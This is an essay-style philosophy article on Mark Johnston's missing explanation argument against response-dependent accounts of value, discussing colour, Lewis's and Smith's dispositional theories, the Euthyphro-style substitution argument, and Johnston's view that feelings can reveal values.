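# The missing explanation argument against response-dependent accounts of value

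## Accounts that define value by our responses

Some philosophers hold that whatever is good, such as a kindness, a friendship or a piece of music, is good because certain people, in certain conditions, would respond to it favourably. Such accounts are called *response-dependent*, a term Mark Johnston introduced in 1989 for concepts closely connected to concepts of how we respond to things. Johnston later raised the missing explanation argument as an objection to many such accounts.

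### From colour to goodness

Colour is the usual place to start:

> x is red if and only if x would look red to normal people in normal conditions.

This is a *biconditional*, an "if and only if" statement, that links a property of things to a response. A tomato in a dark cellar is red even though no one can see it, because it would look red to anyone with ordinary eyesight who carried it into daylight. A white wall under a red lamp looks red but isn't, because the lighting isn't normal. People can therefore be wrong about colours, and if conditions are bad enough, everyone can be wrong at once.

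A thing is square if and only if it looks square to normal people in normal conditions, but this doesn't make squareness response-dependent. In *Response-Dependence*, Yates (2008) follows Crispin Wright in distinguishing properties by whether our judgments determine which things have them. The judgments of normal viewers can be thought of as determining which things are red, but they only reflect which things are already square. The contrast goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. On either answer, an act is pious if and only if the gods love it.

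Wright uses the idea of the *a priori* to tell the cases apart. A statement is a priori if someone can know it just by understanding the concepts in it, without observation. For example, we can know that all widows have been married without surveying them. A related idea, which will matter later, is necessity. A statement is *necessary* if it could not have been false. It is necessary that seven eggs and five eggs make twelve, but not that the box in the fridge holds twelve, since it could have held ten.

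Wright proposed that the biconditional for a response-dependent concept should be a priori, and should remain so when the "normal conditions" are spelled out in independent terms. Without that proviso, even squareness would pass the test. We can know a priori that x is square if and only if x would look square to people who can identify shapes by sight, in conditions good for judging shapes by sight, because these conditions amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right". If we instead specify "statistically normal people" and "well lit and in plain view", the biconditional may still be true, but it takes observation to find out, so squareness fails the test. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, likewise requires that the favourable conditions not be defined simply as the ones that guarantee the response.

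The simplest version for value is the *approval account*:

> x is good if and only if normal people would approve of x under suitable conditions.

If a nurse stays an hour past the end of a shift to sit with a frightened patient, and nobody else ever hears of it, the act is still good on the approval account, provided that normal people would approve of it if, say, they knew the facts and had no stake in the matter. Similarly, a swindler's scheme does not become good because a whole town admires it, if the town would stop admiring it on seeing the books. As with colour, the suitable conditions must be described independently of the property being explained. If "suitable" meant "such that people approve of good things", every theory of goodness could accept the biconditional, and it would be uninformative.

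### Dispositions

The word "would" in these biconditionals indicates a *disposition*, a property of being such as to produce a certain effect in certain conditions. A wine glass's fragility, for example, is its disposition to break when dropped. The effect, breaking, is the *manifestation* of the disposition. The *ground* is the underlying property that makes the glass fragile, which is its molecular structure. A glass can be fragile for a century without ever breaking.

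On the approval account, read in this way, goodness is a disposition to draw approval, and somebody's approving is its manifestation. The ground is whatever it is about the thing that draws the approval. For the nurse's act it might be that the act relieved someone's fear at some cost to the nurse; for a good chair it would be something else entirely. Goodness would thus be a property at one remove. For Yates, a thing has a response-dependent property when some further property of it, whatever that may be, makes us respond to it in a certain way. (Whether every disposition needs a ground, or whether there might be "bare" ones, is an open question in metaphysics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on dispositions.)

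Dispositions like these involve two parties. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis gives the example of himself and a disc, which are disposed so that if they came together, the disc would cause in him a sensation of yellow. We can call this a disposition of the disc to affect Lewis, or a disposition of Lewis to respond to the disc. Approval likewise depends on both the kind of act and the kind of person, and a change in either could end it.

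### Lewis's dispositional theory of value

The approval account does not specify what approving is, which conditions are suitable, or who counts as normal. Lewis's 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value*, reprinted as Lewis (1999), presents a theory that specifies all three. It starts from the rough thought that values are what we are disposed to value. His more careful version is that a thing of the right kind counts as a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

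Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. This differs from simply desiring it, because people can desire things they don't value. A smoker may crave a cigarette but wish the craving gone, and so desire cigarettes without valuing them. People can also value something they don't yet desire, as when someone bored by their grandmother's stories wishes they wanted to hear them. The idea comes from Harry Frankfurt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* adds that the higher-order desire must be intrinsic, so somebody who wants to like golf only because the boss plays it does not value golf.

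The ideal conditions are ones of "full imaginative acquaintance", in which a person has vividly and thoroughly imagined what the thing would be like. They do not require perfect knowledge or perfect virtue. They also let Lewis hold that there are many values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains that different goods may need different acts of imagination, and that it may be impossible to imagine several of them properly at once. For example, a person who is fully imagining a life of quiet study may be unable to imagine a life of adventure properly at the same time.

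Who "we" are depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, points out the limiting case, in which someone who talks about what is valuable speaks only for himself. Lewis hoped that people have enough in common for this not to matter much, but he accepted that he was a subjectivist and called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles". On his view, a person can be wrong about what they would desire to desire simply because they have not imagined it, so the view differs from crude subjectivism, on which whatever anyone thinks about value is automatically true.

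Lewis had more trouble with the modal status of the biconditional. He presented it as an analytic definition, true because of what "value" means. He thought it did not quite follow that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed, but he conceded that the theory "comes too close for comfort". An example from Simon Blackburn shows why this is uncomfortable. If everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, we would conclude that people had got worse, not that cruelty had become all right.

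The standard repair is to add the word "actual" to the biconditional, so that only the approval of people as they actually are counts. If people later came to enjoy cruelty, their approval would not make it good. Yates reviews several problems with this repair. Peter Railton thinks "good" behaves more like "bitter" than like "red". What is bitter to one group may be sweet to another, and a future society that reproduced by cloning might be right to attach no importance to biological kinship. But if we follow Railton and speak only of what is good *for* a population, cruelty is good for any population that approves of it. If we keep "actual", we face Sean Holland's case of a twin planet whose people judge actions good only when they have good consequences, while we judge them good only when people do them from duty. If "good" is tied on each planet to the people who actually live there, the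 two populations mean different things by the word and so cannot disagree, though they certainly seem to. Mark LeBar replies that if the twins' different temperament really justifies their judgments, it would be chauvinistic to insist on ours, and if it doesn't, their judgments need not worry us. This reply does not seem to remove the difficulty, since it relies on a notion of justification that the approval account has yet to explain.

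Michael Smith spoke at the same 1989 symposium, published as Smith, Lewis and Johnston, *Dispositional Theories of Value*, and gave a different account, this one of rightness. Smith holds that an action is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with certain principles of reason. One candidate is a principle of limited altruism: if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, then doing it is, other things being equal, desirable. Since these principles are meant to hold for any rational creature, "we" includes everyone who can reason, and the worry about changing tastes loses much of its force. But the account depends on there being such principles, and Smith has to hope that there are.

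### Why anyone holds such an account

One attraction of response-dependent accounts is that they allow judgments of value to be true. These judgments behave like statements of belief, in that people deny them, argue from them and put them into "if" clauses, as in "if the deal was unfair, they should cancel it". On these accounts, the beliefs are about the dispositions of things to cause responses in us. Things do have such dispositions, and Yates sees no obvious reason to think them less real than the disposition of like charges to repel. But the analysis does not guarantee that any judgment of value is true. Smith says explicitly that if no suitable principles of reason are valid, then strictly speaking every judgment that an action is right is false.

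Smith's own main argument concerns motivation. Moral judgments seem to express beliefs. It also seems that anyone who judges an action right must have some motive to do it, and that having a motive involves having a desire. Yet beliefs and desires are distinct, and it is hard to see how a belief could necessarily bring a desire with it. Emotivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs. Others, such as Philippa Foot, deny that the judgment must come with a motive. On that view, moral education just happens to give many people both the belief and a desire to act on it. A dispositional theorist can try to keep all of these claims. If my belief that I ought to help is a belief about what I would want on proper reflection, then failing to want to help conflicts with my own belief. Smith allows that exhaustion or despair can leave someone without the desire, but a person in that state is to that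 extent irrational.

It is less clear how much of this link to motivation the simple approval account can claim. I may believe that normal people would approve of giving blood and still not be moved to give it, particularly if I don't care what normal people approve of. The link is tighter when the responses are the speaker's own, as they can be for Lewis. Even then, as Nolan observes, it is indirect, because Lewis's account first secures a desire to desire the good, which moves a person to pursue the good only when they also desire it. Smith himself was unsure that Lewis's theory provided the right sort of connection.

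Response-dependent accounts also help explain how we know what is valuable. We can find out that a thing is disposed to evoke a response by having that response, whereas it would be a mystery how anyone found out about values if they were strange entities with no bearing on human psychology. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) says that we ordinarily find out whether a thing is valuable by getting clear on what it is like and seeing whether we respond to it, emotionally and in our motives, as something to value for its own sake. If being valuable is being such as to evoke that response, we should expect this method to work.

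Lewis went further, arguing that when we investigate what is valuable, we ignore the supposed possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value. He argued that his theory explains why we ignore this possibility, since the theory implies that it doesn't exist. Svavarsdóttir doubts that we ignore it, because someone can care a great deal about having spotless surroundings and still wonder whether spotlessness is of much value. She concludes that Lewis has not shown his theory to be a correct analysis of our ordinary concept of value, although one might still defend it as a proposal to reform the concept.

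Finally, such an account needs few metaphysical assumptions, because it reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. Lewis called his theory naturalistic because it requires nothing that we do not need to believe in anyway. *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* describes the same ambition for accounts of reasons to act, as a claim to "metaphysical modesty" that does without platonic forms.

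### Concepts, properties and circles

Svavarsdóttir criticizes a claim about the *concept* of value, or what people grasp when they understand the word. A claim about the *property* is different. People had a concept of water long before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. The discovery was about the substance, and people didn't need to have had hydrogen in mind for it to be true. Similarly, goodness could turn out to be a disposition to draw approval even if we can't learn this from our concept of goodness. The biconditional would then be necessary but not a priori.

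If the concept of goodness just is the concept of a disposition to draw approval, then the property, if there is one, is that disposition, and the biconditional is both a priori and necessary. But discovering that the property is that disposition would not show that the concept is the concept of that disposition. Yates thinks that most writers on response-dependence care about properties but obscure this by talking about concepts. Pettit is an exception. On his theory, responses help to fix what a word picks out but are not part of the nature of the thing.

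It also matters which response the account mentions. Compare the approval account with this:

> x is good if and only if normal people would judge that x is good under suitable conditions.

The approval account is *reductive* because it aims to say what goodness is without mentioning goodness. The version with "judge that x is good" is *non-reductive* because "good" appears on both sides. The biconditional about looking red is also non-reductive, since "red" appears on both sides. A reductive account of colour has to describe the experience some other way, for instance as the kind we have when we look at ripe tomatoes.

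The circle need not be vicious. The second "good" helps to pick out a psychological state by describing what people judge, and goodness could still be the disposition to produce that state. A worse circle threatens the view that a person believes something if and only if an interpreter would attribute that belief to them, since attributing a belief is a mental act with a content, which is what the view was meant to explain. But Yates argues that even with the milder circle, a non-reductive biconditional is unlikely to be a priori, because the concept of goodness can hardly be identical with a longer concept that contains it. Another question is what people would be judging when they judged a thing good, if nothing had yet settled which things are good.

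Whether the approval account is reductive depends on what approval is. If approving of something means judging it good, the two versions are the same. Lewis's account of valuing avoids this, since one can describe a desire to desire something without the word "good".

### Two kinds of "because"

All these accounts make a claim about what makes things good, and the word "because" can express two different relations. "The pipe burst because the water in it froze" is a *causal* explanation, which gives the cause of the bursting. "Anna is an aunt because her sister has a child" is a *constitutive* explanation, which gives what Anna's being an aunt consists in. Anna would have become an aunt the moment the child was born even if she had been asleep on another continent, since the birth did not make her an aunt by setting off a process that eventually reached her.

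When a defender of the approval account says that the nurse's act is good because normal people would approve of it, the "because" is constitutive. When we say that the patient's daughter approved because another nurse told her about the extra hour, it is causal. The biconditional alone supplies neither kind of explanation, since "if and only if" holds in both directions and "because", in either sense, holds in only one.

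## Johnston's argument step by step

### Socrates and Euthyphro

In Plato's dialogue, Euthyphro proposes that the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates gets him to agree that the gods love a pious act because it is pious. Euthyphro also agrees that an act is god-loved because the gods love it, just as a suitcase is a carried thing because somebody carries it, and not the other way round.

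Now suppose that being pious and being god-loved are one and the same. We should then be able to swap the words, and the statement that the gods love a pious act because it is pious becomes:

> The gods love a god-loved act because it is god-loved.

But Euthyphro has just agreed to the reverse, that the act is god-loved because the gods love it. Swapping the words in that statement gives "a pious act is pious because the gods love it", which reverses what he said about piety. Socrates concludes that being pious and being god-loved are different. He does not dispute that the gods love all pious acts and nothing else, but he complains that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to pious acts without saying what piety is.

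The argument works by substitution. Socrates takes an explanation that Euthyphro accepts, replaces one expression in it with another that supposedly comes to the same thing, and arrives at something Euthyphro can't accept. If the original explanation was good, the two expressions don't come to the same thing.

Johnston's argument has the same structure as Socrates's, with two changes. First, Johnston uses empirical explanations, the kind we support by observation. By contrast, *A Psychologistic Theory of Metaphysical Explanation* lists "God loves X because X is good" among explanations that seem true without being causal, and adds that such claims seem false when their two halves are swapped (though some people accept only the reversed claim, that X is good because God loves it). Second, Socrates supposes that piety and being god-loved are identical, whereas Johnston supposes only that two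 statements are equivalent a priori and necessarily. This lets him argue against philosophers who offer a biconditional and no identity, but it also means he needs a principle for when substitution is allowed.

### The substitution principle

Johnston stated the principle in a 1991 paper, *Explanation, Response-Dependence and Judgement-Dependence*. Yates quotes it, and in slightly plainer words it is this:

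> If P and Q are equivalent a priori and necessarily, and "R because P" is a true empirical explanation, then "R because Q" is not an explanatory solecism.

An *explanatory solecism* is a "because" statement that is false a priori. "She is a widow because she never married" is a solecism, since anyone who understands it can tell that it is false. "The bridge fell because it fell" is another, because nothing explains itself. "The bridge fell because its bolts had rusted" is not a solecism even if it is false, since someone would have to inspect the bolts to find out.

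The principle plainly holds when a pension office pays Ruth an allowance because she is a widow. "Ruth is a widow" is equivalent, a priori and necessarily, to "Ruth is a woman whose spouse has died and who has not remarried". If we put the longer phrase into the explanation, it is still perfectly good. The principle requires much less than that, since the new statement doesn't have to be helpful, or even true.

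Johnston's principle covers only a priori equivalences, not all necessary ones. Water is necessarily H₂O, yet "this is water because it is made of H₂O" is informative and "this is water because it is water" is not. The principle allows for this difference because the equivalence between water and H₂O isn't a priori.

Johnston gave another version of the argument in an appendix to *Objectivity Refigured* (1993). *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes on that version, presents a bolder principle. If q because p, and p is a priori equivalent to p\*, then "q because p\*" must also be true. This principle drops the requirement of necessity, and it requires the new explanation to be true, whereas the 1991 principle requires only that it not be a solecism. The bolder principle is therefore easier to attack. A critic needs only one case where swapping a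 priori equivalents turns a true explanation into a false one, while a critic of the 1991 principle needs a case where the result is false a priori. Some critics, including Alexander Miller, doubt even the 1991 principle.

### The argument for red

Johnston designed the argument mainly for qualities we perceive, such as colours. Yates sets it out for red, following Miller. With the steps numbered, it goes like this:

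1. It is a priori and necessary that x is red if and only if x is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
2. Some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are red.
3. If two statements are equivalent a priori and necessarily, putting one for the other cannot turn a true empirical explanation into a solecism.
4. So it is not a solecism to say that some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
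5. But that is a solecism.
6. So it is not both a priori and necessary that x is red if and only if x is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.

Johnston assumes the biconditional only in order to refute it. If the biconditional had the status its defenders claim, a tomato's being red would not explain its disposition to look red. We think it does explain this, so the biconditional leaves us with a missing explanation.

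The argument shows only that we can't accept steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 together. Someone could keep the biconditional and deny that things are disposed to look red because they are red. Johnston thinks this would mean giving up too much, because red is a quality we sense, and he holds that we can sense a quality only if explanations of this sort are true. If a tomato's redness played no part in explaining why the tomato was disposed to look red, it would be hard to say in what sense we saw the redness.

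*How To Speak of The Colors* (Johnston 1992) gives a related reason for taking such explanations seriously. Some of our beliefs about colour are "core" beliefs, meaning that if they turned out to be untrue, we would have trouble saying what they had been untrue of. Johnston includes the belief that a thing's being canary yellow sometimes causally explains our experience of it as canary yellow, and he finds it very plausible that colours must meet this condition to be visible. However, this belief is about what explains the experience, while the argument's premise is about what explains the disposition to produce it. A canary's colour might explain why it looks yellow to me this morning without explaining why it is disposed to look yellow at all. Johnston argued for the stronger claim, about the disposition, in 1998, after Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit had emphasised the difference.

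The biconditional here also says "is disposed to look red" rather than the simpler "would look red". Johnston prefers talk of dispositions because of cases like that of a shy chameleon, which is green in the dark but can tell when someone is about to look at it, and instantly blushes bright red. It is green, yet it would look red to anyone who looked. Johnston holds that the chameleon is disposed to look green but changes before it can show this, just as a fragile cup is still fragile if a watchful angel would make it shatterproof just before it hit the floor. The same thing can happen with value. Suppose someone secretly leaves money for a proud neighbour who would be humiliated if anyone found out. This may be a good thing to do, but if normal people knew about it, it would no longer be the same kindness, and they might not approve. A careful approval account will therefore speak of a disposition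 to draw approval.

### The argument for goodness

With that adjustment, the argument against the approval account runs:

1. It is a priori and necessary that x is good if and only if x is disposed to draw approval from normal people under suitable conditions.
2. Some things are disposed to draw approval from normal people under suitable conditions because they are good.
3. If two statements are equivalent a priori and necessarily, putting one for the other cannot turn a true empirical explanation into a solecism.
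4. So it is not a solecism to say that some things are disposed to draw approval from normal people under suitable conditions because they are disposed to draw approval from normal people under suitable conditions.
5. But that is a solecism.
6. So it is not both a priori and necessary that x is good if and only if x is disposed to draw approval from normal people under suitable conditions.

Suppose someone asks why people would approve of a nurse staying with a frightened patient, and a colleague answers, "Because it was a good thing to do." The answer seems to give a reason, though not a very detailed one. But if the approval account is true a priori and necessarily, we can rewrite the answer as "Because it was the kind of thing people would approve of", which only repeats what the questioner already took for granted.

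The argument still applies if we add the word "actual" to the biconditional, which is the standard repair for the worry that cruelty would become good if tastes changed. We can say that people as they actually are would approve of the nurse's act because it was good. If being good is, a priori and necessarily, being disposed to draw approval from people as they actually are, we can make the same substitution as before. The argument also applies if we change the response. On Lewis's theory, the statement to test is that we would desire to desire friendship, having fully imagined it, because friendship is valuable. Substituting Lewis's definition of value turns this into "we would desire to desire it because we would desire to desire it."

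Johnston needs only the biconditional, with its a priori and necessary status, and the claim that people approve of things because they are good. He never uses the claim that things are good because people would approve of them, so his complaint is not that the two explanations form a circle. A defender could avoid a circle by saying that goodness depends on approval constitutively, while approval depends on goodness causally. But this distinction doesn't answer Johnston unless it also gives us a reason to reject one of his premises.

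In the case of goodness, the least supported premise is that things are disposed to draw approval because they are good. Johnston can support the corresponding premise about red by appealing to the fact that we see red. It is much less obvious that we sense goodness, and a defender of the approval account may say that people approve of the nurse because the patient stopped being afraid.

### Explaining one person's belief

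The 1993 version explains something smaller, which is why one person believes something. Wright's biconditionals are about what people would believe, not how things would look to them, so the lecture notes start from a biconditional of this kind:

> x is red if and only if anyone who has x in plain view, pays attention and has no doubts about the viewing conditions believes that x is red.

Now suppose that John believes a tomato is red because it is red. This is an ordinary causal explanation, in which contact with the red tomato brought about his belief. Substitution gives:

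> John believes that the tomato is red because anyone who has it in plain view, pays attention and has no doubts about the viewing conditions believes that it is red.

The notes add a second version, in which John believes that the tomato is red because he has it in plain view, is attentive, has no doubts about the conditions and believes that it is red. According to *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge*, both statements are solecisms because we can't read either as giving a cause of John's belief.

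The version that mentions only John is certainly empty, because it includes his belief in the explanation of that same belief. But the biconditional doesn't justify this version. It makes the tomato's being red equivalent to a general statement about what anyone would believe in certain conditions, which doesn't imply that John is in those conditions or that he believes anything. Only the general version is a proper substitution, and it isn't so clearly empty. If we learn that John believes the tomato is red because anyone in a good position to see it would, we learn that his belief isn't due to some peculiarity of his eyesight.

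The difference is easier to see with approval. "The patient's daughter approves of what the nurse did because it was good" becomes "The patient's daughter approves of what the nurse did because normal people would approve of it under suitable conditions." This may be a poor explanation of her approval, or even a false one if she approves of everything nurses do. But we can't tell that it is false just by understanding it, so it isn't a solecism by the 1991 definition, and the 1991 principle rules nothing out here. To use this example against the approval account, Johnston would need the bolder principle and an argument that the rewritten explanation isn't true. His case is stronger when the thing explained is the disposition to draw approval, since the substitution then puts the same words on both sides of "because".

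### Why "nauseating" seems to escape

The argument allows that some ordinary concepts are concepts of a disposition to cause a response. The lecture notes give "nauseating" as an example. When we say that a smell nauseates someone because it is nauseating, we don't seem to give a genuine causal explanation. If asked why the smell is disposed to make people feel sick, we would say that the meat has gone off. "Because it's nauseating" sounds empty even before anyone defines the word, so defining it in terms of nausea doesn't take away an explanation we had.

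Johnston describes tasting a juicy apricot on a rough ferry crossing from Melbourne to Hobart and feeling sick. He took the nausea to manifest a disposition of juicy apricots to nauseate him on rough seas. He didn't know which other things had that disposition or what chemistry and biology lay behind it, but he claims there was nothing more to learn about what the disposition itself was. He uses the example to consider how much an experience can reveal. It also suggests why nobody expects "nauseating" to explain nausea, since we conceive of being nauseating only as the power to produce that feeling.

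It is hard to say which other concepts work like "nauseating". "Disgusting" seems similar, and disgust may have come first. On this story, ancestors who felt revulsion at waste and carcasses caught fewer infections, so the feeling spread, and the things that set it off came to seem disgusting in themselves. Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, replies that this story has no more empirical content than its rival, on which our ancestors survived because they were attuned to things that were already disgusting. On the rival story, being disgusting does explain revulsion, and a definition in terms of revulsion would leave that explanation missing. So we can't tell which concepts the argument applies to without first deciding which explanations are true. If goodness explains approval no better than being nauseating explains nausea, the argument doesn't threaten the approval account.

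### Theories in its path

According to the lecture notes, no philosophically interesting concept seems to escape the argument in the way "nauseating" does. Miller's *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) examines the argument as used against four theories, one of which is Euthyphro's view of piety. Wright holds that what a person intends depends partly on what they believe they intend. The objection is that I believe I intend to go to a lecture tomorrow because I do intend to go. Hilary Putnam's "internal realism" ties a statement's truth to our accepting it under ideal conditions, but we would ordinarily say that inquirers in such conditions would accept it because it is true. John McDowell compares awareness of value to perception, and the argument applies to his view if he both ties value to the responses of suitably sensitive people and wants value to explain those responses. Miller argues that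 Johnston is still some distance from refuting any of these views.

Wright may have a way out of this argument, which the lecture notes mention but don't connect to it. People can be self-deceived about their intentions, so Wright's biconditional would have to exclude such cases to hold without exception. But "not self-deceived" comes close to meaning "right about what one intends", so he leaves the exclusion out and accepts that some instances of the biconditional are false. He claims instead that, for any particular person and intention, we are justified a priori in presuming that it holds. That presumption is weaker than a priori equivalence, and the substitution principle applies only to equivalent statements. When the notes apply the argument to Wright, they use a version of the biconditional in which the person is attentive and "not self-deceived", which is not the version he settles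 on.

### What the conclusion covers

Johnston calls a concept *response-dispositional* when we can know a priori that the property it stands for is a disposition to produce a certain response in certain subjects under certain conditions. The response must involve a mental process, so a disposition to make people sweat doesn't count. A concept of this kind would make the biconditional both a priori and necessary. So if the argument works, it shows that our ordinary concept of goodness is not the concept of a disposition to draw approval.

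The biconditional may still be true, though, and we may still discover that goodness is a disposition to draw approval, as we discovered that water is H₂O. Yates makes the same point about red. Socrates' conclusion was stronger because it was about what piety itself is.

This possibility fits awkwardly with the rest of Johnston's argument, however. Suppose we discovered that goodness is the disposition to draw approval. Nothing causes itself, so if the "because" is causal, the claim that things have that disposition because they are good would be false, although it would have taken a discovery to show this. The example of water doesn't support the claim either, since we say that something is water because it is H₂O, not that it is H₂O because it is water. By analogy, a thing would be good because it was disposed to draw approval. So anyone who accepts Johnston's premise as a true causal explanation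 has a reason to reject the identity of the properties as well. The identity remains open mainly to those who think the ordinary explanation is mistaken.

Johnston's paper for the 1989 symposium with Smith and Lewis defined its subject more loosely. There a concept is response-dependent if it depends on concepts of our responses in specified conditions, or if it and they depend on one another. The definition doesn't mention explanation or require a biconditional that is both a priori and necessary, so it contains neither the argument nor its first premise. Yates takes the definition from the 1989 paper and the substitution principle from the 1991 paper, and observes that Johnston mostly treats "response-dependent" and "response-dispositional" as equivalent. The distinction matters, though. Perhaps nobody could understand what it is for a thing to be good without understanding approval, or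 understand approval without understanding goodness. Goodness would then be response-dependent in the 1989 sense, but the argument would not apply to it unless this dependence entailed an a priori and necessary biconditional.

### Revising the concept

If our ordinary concept isn't response-dispositional, we could adopt one that is. Yates attributes this strategy to *Objectivity Refigured*, where Johnston recommends recasting some of our concepts so that they show the dispositional nature of the properties they stand for.

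*How To Speak of The Colors* applies the idea to colour. Johnston thinks that our beliefs about colour, taken together, don't fit the facts. We tend to believe that seeing canary yellow reveals its whole nature, and we also believe that canary yellow explains our experience of it. Science leaves only a few candidates for what explains the experience. Looking at a canary doesn't reveal the nature of two of them, the microscopic structure of surfaces and their disposition to reflect light. That leaves the disposition to look canary yellow. Yet most colours don't look like dispositions. The swirling colours on the back of a compact disc do, because they shift as we move, but a canary's yellow seems to stay the same whoever is looking.

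Johnston asks how much of the ordinary concept of colour we can keep, where some philosophers would conclude that nothing is really coloured. He recommends that we give up the belief that ordinary visual experience reveals the whole nature of colours as they naively seem to be, and think of colours as dispositions to look coloured. His reason is practical. If magenta is a disposition to produce a certain visual response, someone who has that response and takes it to manifest the disposition is acquainted with magenta itself. He thinks we value this acquaintance, and that human interests should guide us when the facts allow more than one way of talking.

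Someone could propose a similar revision for goodness. We could then still say that people would approve of the nurse's act because it relieved someone's fear, but we could no longer explain why the act was disposed to draw their approval by saying it was good. The reviser would also have to give up Lewis's claim to define what "value" already means. Smith (1989) allowed for a similar revision for a different reason. He thought that if the principles of reason his theory needs turned out not to be valid, we could decide that rightness isn't everything we thought it was, and perhaps adopt a relativistic dispositional theory of it.

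Johnston later rejected the dispositional theory of colour, and Yates reports that the missing explanation argument was part of the reason. By the time of *The Authority of Affect*, he was defending the view that feelings such as attraction and revulsion can reveal values that exist whether or not anyone responds to them.

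## Whether we approve of things because they are good

Johnston's argument depends on the claim that some things are disposed to draw approval because they are good. This is harder to accept than the matching claim about colour, because a more specific explanation is nearly always available. Suppose people approve of a nurse staying late with a frightened patient. Once we know that the patient stopped being afraid and that the nurse gave something up to stay, it isn't obvious what "and because it was good" would add to the explanation of their approval.

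### From "nauseating" to "wrong"

Evaluative words differ in how well they explain our responses. Calling a smell "nauseating" can help to explain why someone was sick, since it rules out flu, but it doesn't explain why the smell is disposed to make people sick.

McDowell (1987), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, treats "disgusting" as similar to "nauseating". He allows that it can be true that something is disgusting, but he thinks it is confused to suppose that disgustingness belongs to things independently of us and that we perceive it through disgust. He suggests that disgust is a self-contained psychological state, which we can describe without mentioning any such property. If so, "maggots are disposed to disgust people because they are disgusting" is empty too.

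"Funny" is harder to classify. We can't say that a thing is funny if it makes people laugh, because people also laugh from embarrassment. McDowell suggests that perhaps we can identify the right response only as amusement, and understand amusement only as finding something funny. In that case, we can't describe the response that funniness is supposed to explain without mentioning funniness. Still, "they laughed because it was funny" is an ordinary thing to say, and it rules out that they were laughing from nerves or to please the boss.

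Johnston contrasts beauty with the effect of a tea that gives him pleasant hallucinations. If the tea doesn't affect other people this way, he should conclude that it is pleasantly hallucinogenic *for him*. It would be absurd to insist that they ought to hallucinate too. But if others are unmoved by a view he finds beautiful, he has to conclude either that he was wrong, perhaps because he was in a sentimental mood, or that they are missing something. He can't settle the matter by calling the view "beautiful for me". He thinks the same holds for "disgusting" and similar words, but this is less convincing, because someone who can't stand blue cheese will usually grant that it is disgusting only to them. Johnston could reply that this person is really calling the cheese disagreeable, which he treats as a different judgement.

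Adding "for me" to "wrong" sounds at least as odd as adding it to "beautiful". ("Good for me" is common, but it means that something benefits me.) Yet a causal reading is least natural for "good" and "wrong". Theft, neglect and a broken promise are all wrong, but they have little in common that could act on anyone's mind the way light from a tomato acts on the eye. So "because it is F" can sound like a better explanation without sounding any more causal. The explanation seems better when people's responses can be mistaken and they can defend them by pointing out that the thing is F.

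### The urge to turn doorknobs

In "The Authority of Affect", Johnston argues directly that feelings can respond to values that are already there. By *affect* he means being drawn to something or repelled by it before making any judgement about it. He focuses on very specific values, such as the particular way one tune is charming or one crime horrific. He thinks no one can know about these without having been moved by them.

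Johnston adapts an example from Warren Quinn. Suppose I have a strong urge to turn doorknobs counterclockwise, though I don't want to open the doors and don't care how the knobs feel in my hand. The urge might well get me to turn them, but turning them would make no sense to me. By contrast, someone who wants to hear a song again because its loveliness has struck them doesn't need to ask why they want to hear it. Johnston uses the term "the *authority* of affect" for this power of feelings to make a desire or action seem fitting, so that no further justification is needed.

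Perhaps the urge to turn doorknobs makes no sense because I don't judge that turning them is worthwhile. Johnston replies with an example in which he thinks he should eat his fifth protein bar of the day, because he wants to put on weight, but it tastes so bad that he can't. He is acting against his own judgement, but his behaviour is intelligible. If he did force the bar down, he might wonder why he was doing it, even while thinking that there was some reason to.

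The urge would still be alien to me if resisting it were agony and giving in were a relief. I would be like someone who compulsively washes their hands. Not wanting to have the urge isn't what makes it alien, either. An addict who plays chess online all day may wish to be rid of the desire but still understand it, because chess really appeals to them. Johnston also imagines having an automatic urge to shout obscenities in department meetings. He comes to welcome the urge because it gives him a reputation as someone not to be messed with, but it remains alien to him.

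Lewis holds that valuing something is desiring to desire it, but he counts only intrinsic higher-order desires. His theory therefore doesn't imply that the shouting professor values shouting, because the professor wants the urge to shout only for the sake of his reputation.

Johnston's own explanation is that the urge doesn't show me anything good about turning doorknobs. He compares it to sudden clairvoyance. If detailed convictions about the next room came into my head, with no images or sounds, I would want to know why I should trust them. I normally wouldn't ask that if I heard the same things through the wall, because hearing puts me in touch with what is going on there. He argues that feeling can likewise put us in touch with what is good or bad about a thing.

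He describes how this might work for a gardener deciding where to plant some shrubs. The gardener has a standing interest in how gardens look, so they pay close attention as they imagine cherry laurels next to rhododendrons. A garish clash stands out, and the general interest turns into revulsion at that arrangement. The revulsion both reveals the clash and moves the gardener to plant the shrubs differently. The gardener doesn't have to judge that the arrangement is ugly in order to be moved, although they can go on to make that judgement.

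If Johnston is right, some of our responses occur because a value was there to be sensed. He connects this with the missing explanation argument only in a footnote, where he says that a dispositional theorist can't explain our ability to sense such values in the obvious way, by appealing to the values themselves. He doesn't press the argument in this paper, so the doorknob example can support its premise without assuming its conclusion. The support is limited because the paper concerns charm, ugliness and the like, and Johnston treats our considered beliefs about what is good as summaries of many such experiences, which we have tested by acting on them. Our approval of the nurse may rest on such a belief, in which case an ability to sense value would explain it only indirectly.

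### What the rival views can explain

Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, replies that Johnston hasn't ruled out that rival views can explain the same facts equally well. He adds that a feeling might reveal a value without literally sensing it. Grief, for example, might make someone realize how much a friendship was worth.

A dispositional theorist can explain the doorknobs fairly simply. However vividly I imagine turning them, I don't want to want to turn them. On Lewis's theory, this is evidence that turning doorknobs has no value for me to respond to. But the more fully I imagine hearing the song, the more I want to care about it.

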